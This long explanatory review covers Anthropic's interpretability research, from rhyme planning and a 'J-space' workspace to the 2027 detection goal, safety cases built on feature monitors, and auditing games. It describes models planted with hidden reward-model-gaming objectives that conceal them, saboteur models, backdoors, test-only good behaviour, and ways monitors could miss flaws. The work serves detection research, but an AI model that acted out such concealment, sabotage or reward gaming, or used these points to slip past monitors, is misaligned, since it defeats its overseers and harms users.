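The team has used three different methods to study how Claude plans a rhyme, so the results can be compared. In the best-known example, the model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In 2025 the researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began the second line of a poem. They had expected it to improvise and select a rhyme only at the end of the line. The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. When the researchers suppressed both candidates and strengthened a feature for "green", the ending was affected only if they intervened at the line break.

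The plan also affected the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, so the model was writing towards its chosen ending. When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70% of the time. One example they present as a success ends in "hare", so they may have scored this a little generously. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model had not planned ahead in the others, or the dictionary had no features for the planned words.

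TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the finding contradicted a common view that language models are sophisticated autocomplete. One example of a planned rhyme is enough to refute the claim that models never plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the same couplet in 2026, using a natural language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned the rabbit, a playful children's verse, and a joke about to reach its punchline. Someone who had never seen an attribution graph could understand this at once. But the description also included a request for help with rhymes and a sentence about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

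When the researchers edited "rabbit" to "mouse", they also changed the carrot to cheese and "habit" to "house", so they were replacing a whole scene, whereas the 2025 experiments had changed specific features. The edit redirected the line about half the time. The researchers suggested that it sometimes failed because the plan mattered more at another layer, was spread over several tokens, or was lost in translation into words and back. The success rates of 50% and 70% are not comparable, because the models, poems and interventions were all different.

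The NLA gave an impression of the model's whole state, including the tone of the poem, without anyone having to label features. The graph showed how the plan came about and what effect it had. The NLA's description doesn't show that the sound of "it" suggested the candidates, or that the choice of "rabbit" led to the word "like". Since the researchers already knew about the rabbit, this case is stronger evidence that an NLA can recover a known plan than that it can discover an unknown one.

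A third method, the Jacobian lens, showed similar planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens already showed "fight" as the model began the next line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme had also changed, so the plan was again shaping the line before the model reached its end. The lens takes far fewer resources to use than the other two methods, but it did not show how the model had chosen the word.

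Researchers have found planned rhymes in three models with three methods, so the rhymes are much less likely to be an artefact of one tool. These findings do not show how often models plan, or whether they plan the same way in tasks with higher stakes than writing a couplet.

### A theory of the human mind as a guide

The global workspace paper examined the broader question of how a model organises its information. It drew on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious access in humans. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing.

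The team found something similar in the J-space, its name for the small part of Claude's activity that the Jacobian lens picks out. For example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The most informative experiments showed what the model could do without the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. So the model represents the language in more than one form, and it uses the J-space to report the language or reason about it.

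A similar experiment concerned line length. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters it has written. The count did not appear in the J-space while the model was just continuing a text, but it did when the researchers asked for the number or only for its first letter. The model correctly answered "F" for forty-six, and when the researchers changed the forties to sixties in the J-space, it answered "S".

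The team also tested whether different processes read the same representation by swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages, continents and so on. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

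Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, the model could hardly answer questions that needed two reasoning steps, but it could still classify a text's sentiment and answer factual multiple-choice questions. It solved maths problems much better when it could write down its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in the workspace.

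The workspace account makes a claim about how the model works across many tasks, so it is more general than the 2025 case studies, but it explains much less of the mechanism. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compared the findings with the human brain. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, the two neuroscientists had developed a version of the theory that says how neurons could form a workspace. They called the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but pointed out several differences:

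| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Usually three or four items in working memory | About six unrelated words across the layers, one or two in any one layer |
| Entry | A sudden jump in brain activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus | A blend of two country names settles on one of them about 38% of the way through the layers |
| Physical basis | Neurons with long-range connections | Directions spread across ordinary units |
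| Extended thought | Feedback loops between brain areas | A fixed number of layers, then rereading what the model has written |
| Access to the past | Fades within seconds | Attention can retrieve information from any earlier token |

Dehaene and Naccache consider the physical basis important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious. The original question in mechanistic interpretability was how the network physically carries out a computation. A workspace explanation describes the role information plays, so two systems with very different circuits could both fit it.

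The 2026 paper also departs from the team's earlier approach by starting with a theory of the human mind and looking for evidence that Claude fits it. Olah had warned against this kind of top-down search, and in 2025 the team had wanted a microscope that made as few assumptions as possible.

There are two good replies. First, the team selected the J-space only for its connection to what the model can say, and Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work, told Dehaene and Naccache that the team discovered its wider role in reasoning afterward. Second, the two neuroscientists suggested some of the later tests while the paper was still in progress, so the team could not have picked those tests for results it already knew.

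One of these tests compared doing something automatically with deliberately avoiding it. The researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well Claude named France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction of the last word when there were many words in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested this sort of test because people seem to need conscious access to connect events across a gap.

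These results are impressive evidence that the theory is a good source of experiments. They are weaker evidence that it is right, since the findings are also compatible with other accounts of consciousness, as Dehaene and Naccache accept. Their commentary is not entirely detached, because they helped develop the theory, Anthropic hosts the commentary on its site, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first draft. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of conscious processing, though it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. The team took no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

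The distinction between flexible and automatic processing matters more for safety than the name of the theory. The J-space can reveal a plan the model is working out, but Claude breaks lines and continues Spanish texts without relying on the J-space. The researchers warned that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforced it often enough, and that the lens might then miss it.

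## Reliable detection of model problems as a goal

A tool that misses some harmful behaviour can still be worth using, but anyone who relies on it needs to know roughly how much it misses. The team's older aims had no figures or dates, so nobody could check whether they had been met. The detection target that Amodei announced in April 2025 has a deadline, which is now close.

### Three statements in one essay

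Amodei's essay contains three statements about detecting problems in models. People easily run them together, but they differ in how much they promise and by when:

| Name | What interpretability should achieve | When | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain scan" | A high probability of finding a wide range of issues | No date | Long-run aspiration |
| "MRI for AI" | Reliable diagnosis of problems, even in very advanced AI | Within 5–10 years, so about 2030–2035 | Amodei's personal bet |
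| Detection target | "Reliably detect most model problems" | By 2027 | Company goal |

The brain scan would be a general checkup. Amodei says it should find, for example, tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI before and after treatment. The forecast of a true "MRI for AI" depends on the field continuing on its current trajectory. The 2027 target appears in a single sentence, in a passage urging other researchers and companies to work on interpretability.

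The company aimed for 2027, although its chief executive, Amodei, was betting on 2030 to 2035. He probably chose the earlier date because he expected to need the tool by then, but felt confident of having it only by the later dates. Alternatively, the target might concern ordinary models and the bet very advanced ones. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, in which case the models of 2027 would be very advanced.

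The essay also uses the MRI comparison in two ways. Near the beginning, Amodei describes an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is close to a full mechanistic account. By the end, the MRI is a way to diagnose problems. Hospital MRIs only do the second, since a radiologist can find a tumour without being able to explain how the patient's body works. So a team could build a tool that diagnoses a model's problems and still be very far from fully understanding how the model works.

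### What the target would have to specify

"Reliably detect most model problems" sounds measurable, but nobody could grade it without first settling what several of the words mean.

The word "problems" is the hardest to define because Amodei's examples for the brain scan are so different. A given model more or less has or lacks a tendency to deceive. Nearly every model is vulnerable to some jailbreak, so detecting that a model has this problem is no achievement, while finding every individual jailbreak is a task with no known end. A cognitive weakness such as poor arithmetic will show up in an ordinary test. A grader would need a list of problems drawn up in advance, but the list couldn't include problems nobody has thought of, and finding those is a large part of the reason for looking inside a model.

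Whether a method detects "most" problems depends on how one counts, so Anthropic could call a result a success and a critic could call it a failure even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose an examiner tests a method on 20 flawed models, and it identifies 11 of the 12 that flatter their users, 3 of the 5 that cheat on coding tests and none of the 3 that sabotage the work they are given. The method has found 70% of the problems, and more than half of the cases in two of the three kinds, but it has missed every case of sabotage, the kind that matters most.

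Detecting problems reliably means avoiding false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a method flags 90% of models with a hidden flaw but also 10% of sound ones. If 50 models in 1,000 have the flaw, the method will flag 45 of them along with 95 sound models, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Investigators would then need another way to tell which alarms are real. The share of false alarms grows as the problem gets rarer, and serious problems are hopefully rare.

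It also matters whether interpretability finds flaws that other methods would miss. If a researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to find a flaw that a colleague would have found just by chatting with the model, then interpretability can detect the flaw but isn't needed to. A fair test would give the tools to one group of investigators and not to another.

The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean by the start of 2027 (four weeks after Lindsey's December update) or by the end of that year.

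Amodei knew that the practice was immature. He argued against legally requiring AI MRIs because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do, which suggests that Anthropic didn't have a precise test in mind for itself either.

### A safety case built on monitored features

In a 2024 post about possible safety cases, Anthropic had already sketched one way detection could support a decision to use a powerful model. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. One sketch in the post relies on mechanistic interpretability and is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer whose model might be capable of sabotage, for instance by slipping vulnerabilities into code, behaving well only when tested, or corrupting the checks on another model. All the evidence in the sketch is also imaginary, and deliberately optimistic.

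The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model.
2. It looks for features related to sabotage. A weaker model, which the developer doesn't suspect of being able to deceive it, labels all the features. Researchers also record which features activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
3. Researchers sort the candidates by hand. A feature for deception is of moderate concern, because a single instance may do little harm. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
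4. The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model. A feature of high concern ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
5. To catch a model that behaves well only in tests, researchers tell it either that this is a test or that nobody is watching. They adjust features related to truth so that the model believes them, and check whether its behaviour differs between the two cases.

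Throughout, the developer avoids training the model on any of these features, because that might teach it to do the same harmful things without being detected.

The argument does not require the features to be the units in which the model actually computes. The developer claims only that the model can't engage in seriously harmful reasoning without setting off a detector. A smoke alarm company can justify a similar claim without much theory of combustion, by testing that its alarm goes off when there is a fire and not when someone makes toast. The developer's claim requires much less than enumerative safety, which would have required a complete and correct list of features.

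The developer runs the test on three model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. Some of the features of concern have to activate every time one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive when it behaves well. Switching them off also has to prevent the harmful behaviour, which would show that they help cause it rather than merely accompany it. In a more laborious version of the test, researchers repeat the whole procedure on each organism, from training the dictionary onwards, without using any information about how the organism was made.

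A red team and a blue team then play a game. The red team produces a model that will do harm in some specific situation and tries to get it past the blue team, which applies the developer's entire procedure. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team is watching. It must also explain how the model's flaw could plausibly arise in training. It can't simply edit the weights so that the model reacts to one strange phrase, unless it can offer a plausible explanation, such as an attacker planting that phrase in the training data. In the sketch, the blue team catches every model, either before it does harm or while it is doing harm.

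Anthropic listed many ways this could go wrong. A feature for intending harm might well activate when the model writes dialogue for Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and it may be hard to distinguish this from the model itself planning harm. The sketch leaves very little room for such mistakes. If people had 10 million conversations a day with the model, and a feature of high concern activated wrongly in one in a million of them, the first day would bring ten false alarms. That is more than a handful, so under the sketch the developer would have to withdraw a good model.

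Another difficulty is missing features. To deal with them, the sketch proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If a backdoor took 1,000 examples and a feature took 100, an autoencoder trained on a tenth of the model's data would see about 100 examples of the backdoor, just enough to learn it. A flaw that nobody planted should need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the autoencoder should learn the features for that flaw too. Anthropic doubted that the real numbers would be so convenient, and suspected that the method might require an unreasonable number of examples or features.

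Not assuming that features are real also helps less than it first appears to. Anthropic conceded that the detectors would probably work well only if a consistent set of features, or circuits, explained most of the model's reasoning. If the model's representations shifted during a very long conversation, for example, it might start to scheme in a way the features could no longer detect.

In the same post, Anthropic suggested that a broadly similar argument could use supervised probes, trained directly on examples of good and bad behaviour, instead of feature dictionaries. Such probes do not require breaking a network down into its parts, so the team could reach its detection target without making progress towards a full mechanistic account. It could perhaps also make progress towards that account without reaching the target.

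### What three catches out of three would prove

Suppose the developer's method catches all three model organisms. Let m be its miss rate, the share of all flawed models that it would fail to catch. If the three organisms are a random sample of flawed models, the chance of catching every one of n models is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

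(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3, m is 0.63, so a method that misses 63% of flawed models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

| Flawed models tested, with every one caught | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Catching three out of three doesn't show that a method catches most problem models, because a method that catches only half would still catch all three one time in eight. It takes five out of five to show that a method catches more than half. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if the method misses one.

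Testing the same three organisms in thousands of conversations does little to change this. It gives a good estimate of how often the method detects those three flaws, but the developer wants to know how often it detects flaws in general, and for that the sample size is still three.

The game between the red and blue teams would add more cases. But flawed models are hard to make, and Anthropic wasn't sure how to score the game. If the blue team loses a round, improves its method and wins every later round, the earlier rounds no longer count, because they tested a different method. After enough rounds, the blue team may also become good at catching the sort of flaw red teams know how to make.

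The deeper problem is that all these figures assume the test cases are representative. Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned, dangerous models to sample from. If real misalignment arises in some way that the model organisms don't imitate, catching 59 out of 59 reveals little about it, and a sample of 5,000 wouldn't help. The figures could also understate how reliably real flaws would be caught, since a skilled red team may hide a flaw better than training would by accident.

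Even so, the 2027 target could be restated in a form that someone could grade. An outside group might supply a mix of 60 sound models and 60 flawed ones, with the kinds of flaw agreed on by both sides beforehand. Investigators with interpretability tools would have to find at least 37 of the flaws, the minimum needed to conclude with 95% confidence that they find more than half. They would also need to stay under an agreed number of false alarms and do better than investigators without the tools. This test would not be especially demanding, but Anthropic does not seem to have published anything so specific.

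### From an affirmative case to a retired goal

Anthropic's official policies are better evidence of what it has committed to do than one sentence in an essay. Its main safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it had not yet defined the fourth level, ASL-4. It expected that this level might require methods that did not yet exist, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things.

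In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the higher levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was generally impossible to provide at the time. It also committed to pausing if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to meet its own requirements. On paper, slow progress in safety research, possibly including interpretability, could have stopped the company from building more powerful models.

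Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect the month after Amodei's essay, kept the idea of affirmative evidence. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence could concern the model's capabilities, its alignment, or safeguards such as monitoring. The passage doesn't mention interpretability, so the company could make its case without it.

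This requirement was beginning to matter by February 2026. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, even though its policy did not yet require it to make an affirmative case.

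Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the affirmative case. The company instead planned systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", for when AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the same wording.

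Interpretability thus gained an explicit place in the company's plans, but with a lower standard to meet. Between 2023 and 2026, the question changed from whether interpretability could show that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe to whether the company had used interpretability in a meaningful way. An assessment can meet the 2026 standard and still leave everyone uncertain about whether the model is safe.

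Anthropic still thought that somebody should provide a strong argument for safety. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, noted that this was now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow on its own. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive partly because they had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest policy to promises the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge for itself whether it had met them.

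Those goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that Anthropic introduced with the new policy. The company said it would openly grade its progress towards them, but described them as "not hard commitments". One goal was to assess whether Claude behaved in line with its constitution, the document that sets out the character and principles Anthropic thinks the model should have. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would aim to use interpretability in these assessments so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably by applying its assessments to models deliberately made misaligned. The deadline was 1 October 2026.

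This goal was less ambitious than the 2027 target but better defined in one respect. Interpretability had to add meaningful signal beyond what researchers can learn from behaviour alone, so it would not be enough to find only what a colleague would have found by chatting with the model. Anthropic did not specify how much extra signal would be meaningful. It had high confidence in achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the parts that involved interpretability. One reason was that researchers might not finish interpretability work on a new model by the time the company wanted to release it.

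On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. Another part of the goal was a regular check of training data against the constitution. The company no longer ran this check routinely because it had turned up nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching.

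Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about this later. Anthropic (2026) revised the roadmap that day but did not add a new alignment goal. The revised roadmap still lists what Anthropic expects to have done before AI can automate top-level research, including consistent, systematic alignment audits. Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

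The company reported real progress on most of its goal, so it would be unfair to call this a plain failure. But it did not state whether interpretability had provided information that behavioural methods had not, which was the one part of the goal that would have measured interpretability's contribution. Interpretability evidence in a system card shows that researchers used these methods, but they may have learned the same thing from the model's behaviour.

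The company reported more precise results for another roadmap goal, which it declared complete on the same day. The goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. An automated system and the human participants had attacked the same three generations of safeguards, using the same eight questions. The system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 comparisons and beat it in the other 23. The results were more precise partly because jailbreaks are easier to score than hidden intentions, but also because this goal specified beforehand what the system had to beat.

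### The 2027 target since 2025

Anthropic does not seem to have announced that it has met, changed or abandoned the 2027 target. The roadmap includes other goals with 2027 deadlines but not this one, and Amodei's sentence remains the only clear public statement of the target.

In December 2026 Lindsey described priorities for the interpretability team that overlap with the target, but did not restate it. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in use, especially when the model doesn't put its reasoning into words. It also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

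Only the first of these two activities is detection. Root-cause investigations begin after somebody has noticed a problem, so they could all succeed while the team still failed to detect most problems. They may well improve detection later, if investigators learn what to look for. But someone grading the 2027 target should not count a good explanation of a known incident as detection.

### Nanda's doubts about reliability

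Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability was unlikely ever to provide highly reliable safeguards against very advanced AI. He was criticising an argument he had once accepted, that developers should look inside a model to check for deception. According to this argument, a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, so its behaviour proves little, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Amodei makes the first half of it when he compares questioning a model about deception to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

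Nanda agreed that behaviour is poor evidence, but he complained that people noticed every weakness in behavioural tests and then assumed that interpretability had no equally serious ones. Its tools leave part of the model unexplained, and researchers misread some of what they find. They have no known correct account of what a model is computing to check their results against, so it is hard to tell whether a new method is better than the last one. Models also seem to contain many messy rules of thumb alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guessed that deception would be among the tidier ones, but was not sure.

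His most important point is that no one knows how much of a model researchers would have to understand to be confident that it has no mechanism for deception. It might be 90%, or 99%, or 99.99%. He was more optimistic that interpretability could show that a particular model *is* misaligned. Amodei has a similar hope, and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. One clear discovery would be enough for that, whereas finding no problems is reassuring only to the extent that the methods would have detected them.

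Nanda could hold this view and still think the 2027 target achievable. He used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he was thinking mainly of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Detecting most of the problems in the models of 2027 is a much easier task. He also made an exception for new research methods and for large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem, which he felt unable to predict. His view would count against the target only if the aim were to treat a model as safe because a method that finds most problems had found none.

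### One safeguard among several

Nanda still thought developers should use interpretability as one of many imperfect safeguards. At first he took Amodei to be calling it the only reliable way to detect deception, but he later acknowledged that Amodei's essay does not make that claim. Amodei wrote in a footnote that he did not mean to present interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk.

A method can be valuable without being reliable if it is one of several safeguards. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of serious flaws. An interpretability method might be less reliable and miss 50%, but if its misses are independent of the tests' misses, only 10% of serious flaws will escape both, half as many as escape the tests alone. A method that catches 80% of serious flaws adds nothing if the tests already catch the same ones.

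The safeguards' combined reliability therefore depends on whether they fail in different cases. If each one missed half of all flaws independently of the others, ten together would miss about one in a thousand, which is the level of reliability Nanda had in mind. But real safeguards are rarely so independent. For instance, a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe work from the same activations, so both will probably miss a flaw that leaves no clear trace there.

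Nanda suggested several ways to fit interpretability into such a combination. A linear probe takes very little compute to run, so a developer could apply it to every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a slower and more expensive check. Researchers could use their access to a model's internals to make it behave as though it weren't being tested, which would make behavioural tests more informative, much as in Anthropic's safety case sketch. They could also use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour and then check these by other means, so it would matter less if some were wrong.

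To keep interpretability independent of the other safeguards, Amodei's essay advises against training a model directly on interpretability results, or consulting those results too often when deciding how to train it. He compares ordinary alignment training to the material a student learns from and interpretability to the final exam. A model trained to produce good interpretability results may learn to pass the exam without becoming any safer, so the results would no longer be evidence of safety.

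This doesn't fit well with his picture of a doctor who scans, treats and scans again. A developer who keeps adjusting the training in response to scans will eventually get a clean one, either because the flaw is gone or because the scan can no longer detect it. Doctors don't have this problem, because treating a tumour doesn't tend to hide it from the scanner. The same concern applies to Lindsey's plan to catch misalignment during training. Finding a problem there is useful, but each time developers use a finding to change the training, they make the tool a little less reliable.

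Nanda thought that for the first very powerful systems, reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to detect problems than interpretability. Since then, newer models have come to reveal less in that reasoning, so more problems will get past this check to other safeguards. Methods that inspect activations will have to catch them without help from what the model has written.

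## What audits of models have shown

One way to test such methods is to hide a flaw in a model and ask people who know nothing about the flaw to find it. Anthropic's researchers call this an auditing game. The contest between red and blue teams in the safety case sketch was imaginary, but since 2025 the company has run real ones. It has also used some of the same tools on models it was about to release. Auditors may try to find a planted flaw, explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed, or rule out flaws that nobody has found. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

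### A model that played to its grader

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective about its own training. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a chat model that exploits them can get high scores for bad answers.

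To give the target this knowledge, the researchers added documents to its training text about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, but others could harm users, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor would therefore find dozens of odd habits, all caused by the target doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

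Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer could, and did not find the objective.

People with inside access to a model can find a hidden objective that nobody told them to look for. It is much less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and that data included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A company auditing its own model will normally have the training data too, but a flaw that arises by accident is unlikely to come with documents that explain it.

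### Agents in place of human auditors

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start each game with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of these agents.

One is an investigator that can chat with the target, examine its internals and search its training data. It won the Marks game 13% of the time under conditions the researchers considered realistic, and it often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

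Interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were both key to winning. But the autoencoder helped only if the researchers had trained it on the same data as the target. The agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later worried that an autoencoder might be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. If so, it would not help find a flaw that a model had learned by combining information from many documents, none of which stated the flaw.

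Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This is the only score from the 2025 agents that comes close to detecting most problems without being told what to look for, and the agent achieved it by talking to the models rather than looking inside them. Because the test had only ten behaviours, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 39% at 95% confidence. The agent also flags many suspicious-looking transcripts, which a person has to read to find the real problems.

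The last agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, so it is useful only once someone has a suspicion to test. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.

The researchers pointed out that the behaviours they had planted might not resemble real ones. They had also developed the investigator agent on the same game they used to score it. They took precautions against overfitting, but its 42% score may still be higher than it would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

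### The same game without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could read the Marks model's motive from its activations alone. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on generic text that included no Oxford documents. The NLA still had some implicit knowledge of those documents because it was built from copies of the target model. This advantage is fair, because an auditor of a production model would build an NLA in the same way.

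The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the paper describing the game. It had to identify the root cause of the model's misbehaviour and as many of the resulting habits as it could. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

The results depended on which training data the agent could search. Anthropic gave the win rates for the hardest case, in which it could search none:

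| Training data available to the agent | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Won 12–15% of the time |
| Text from the first stage of training, including the Oxford documents | Did well by searching | No improvement |
| Data from every stage | Did worse than with first-stage text alone | Improved |

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. When the agent succeeded with the NLA, it typically got the model to show one of its habits, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations throughout the response. Some descriptions labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models, most often those of activations at the marker that opens the model's turn.

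Agents with more training data did worse. They seemed to assume that misbehaviour must come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. Agents that had only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the NLA was nearly a distraction for them.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mainly helped them work out why habits they had already seen belonged together. This is valuable because a developer who knows the cause can try to remove it instead of suppressing habits one by one.

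The NLA might also have done worse on a model whose flaw was really unknown. An NLA works on a single layer, and the researchers chose one just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Their NLAs for other Claude models used a layer two thirds of the way through. When they tried that depth on the Marks model, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who followed the usual practice could easily have missed the root cause. The comparison with the SAE is still fair, because the SAE used the same layer and didn't help, but the 12–15% is probably too high.

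These rates can't be compared with the 13% and 42% from 2025, because the auditor, its software and the grading were all different. The 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so the researchers added a rule to correct this. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, then left it unchanged for all the runs.

If an auditor ran ten agents, each with an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditor would have no answer key. Picking out a correct report would depend on how easily people can check its claims, which this game did not measure.

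### Other planted flaws

One model with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for conclusions about detection. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, along with an agent whose tools can be swapped. Sheshadri (2026) reports that how hard a model is to audit depends greatly on its training. Models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and more effective training against confessing made models harder to audit. The Marks model learned about reward models from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier models to audit.

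Interpretability tools also did not do very well in AuditBench. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that only converse with the model, especially ones that use another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help when an agent had to decide how to use them. This may be partly because the agent lacked skill, in which case better agents would get better results with the same tools.

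*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones, and identified all three saboteurs without flagging either benign model.

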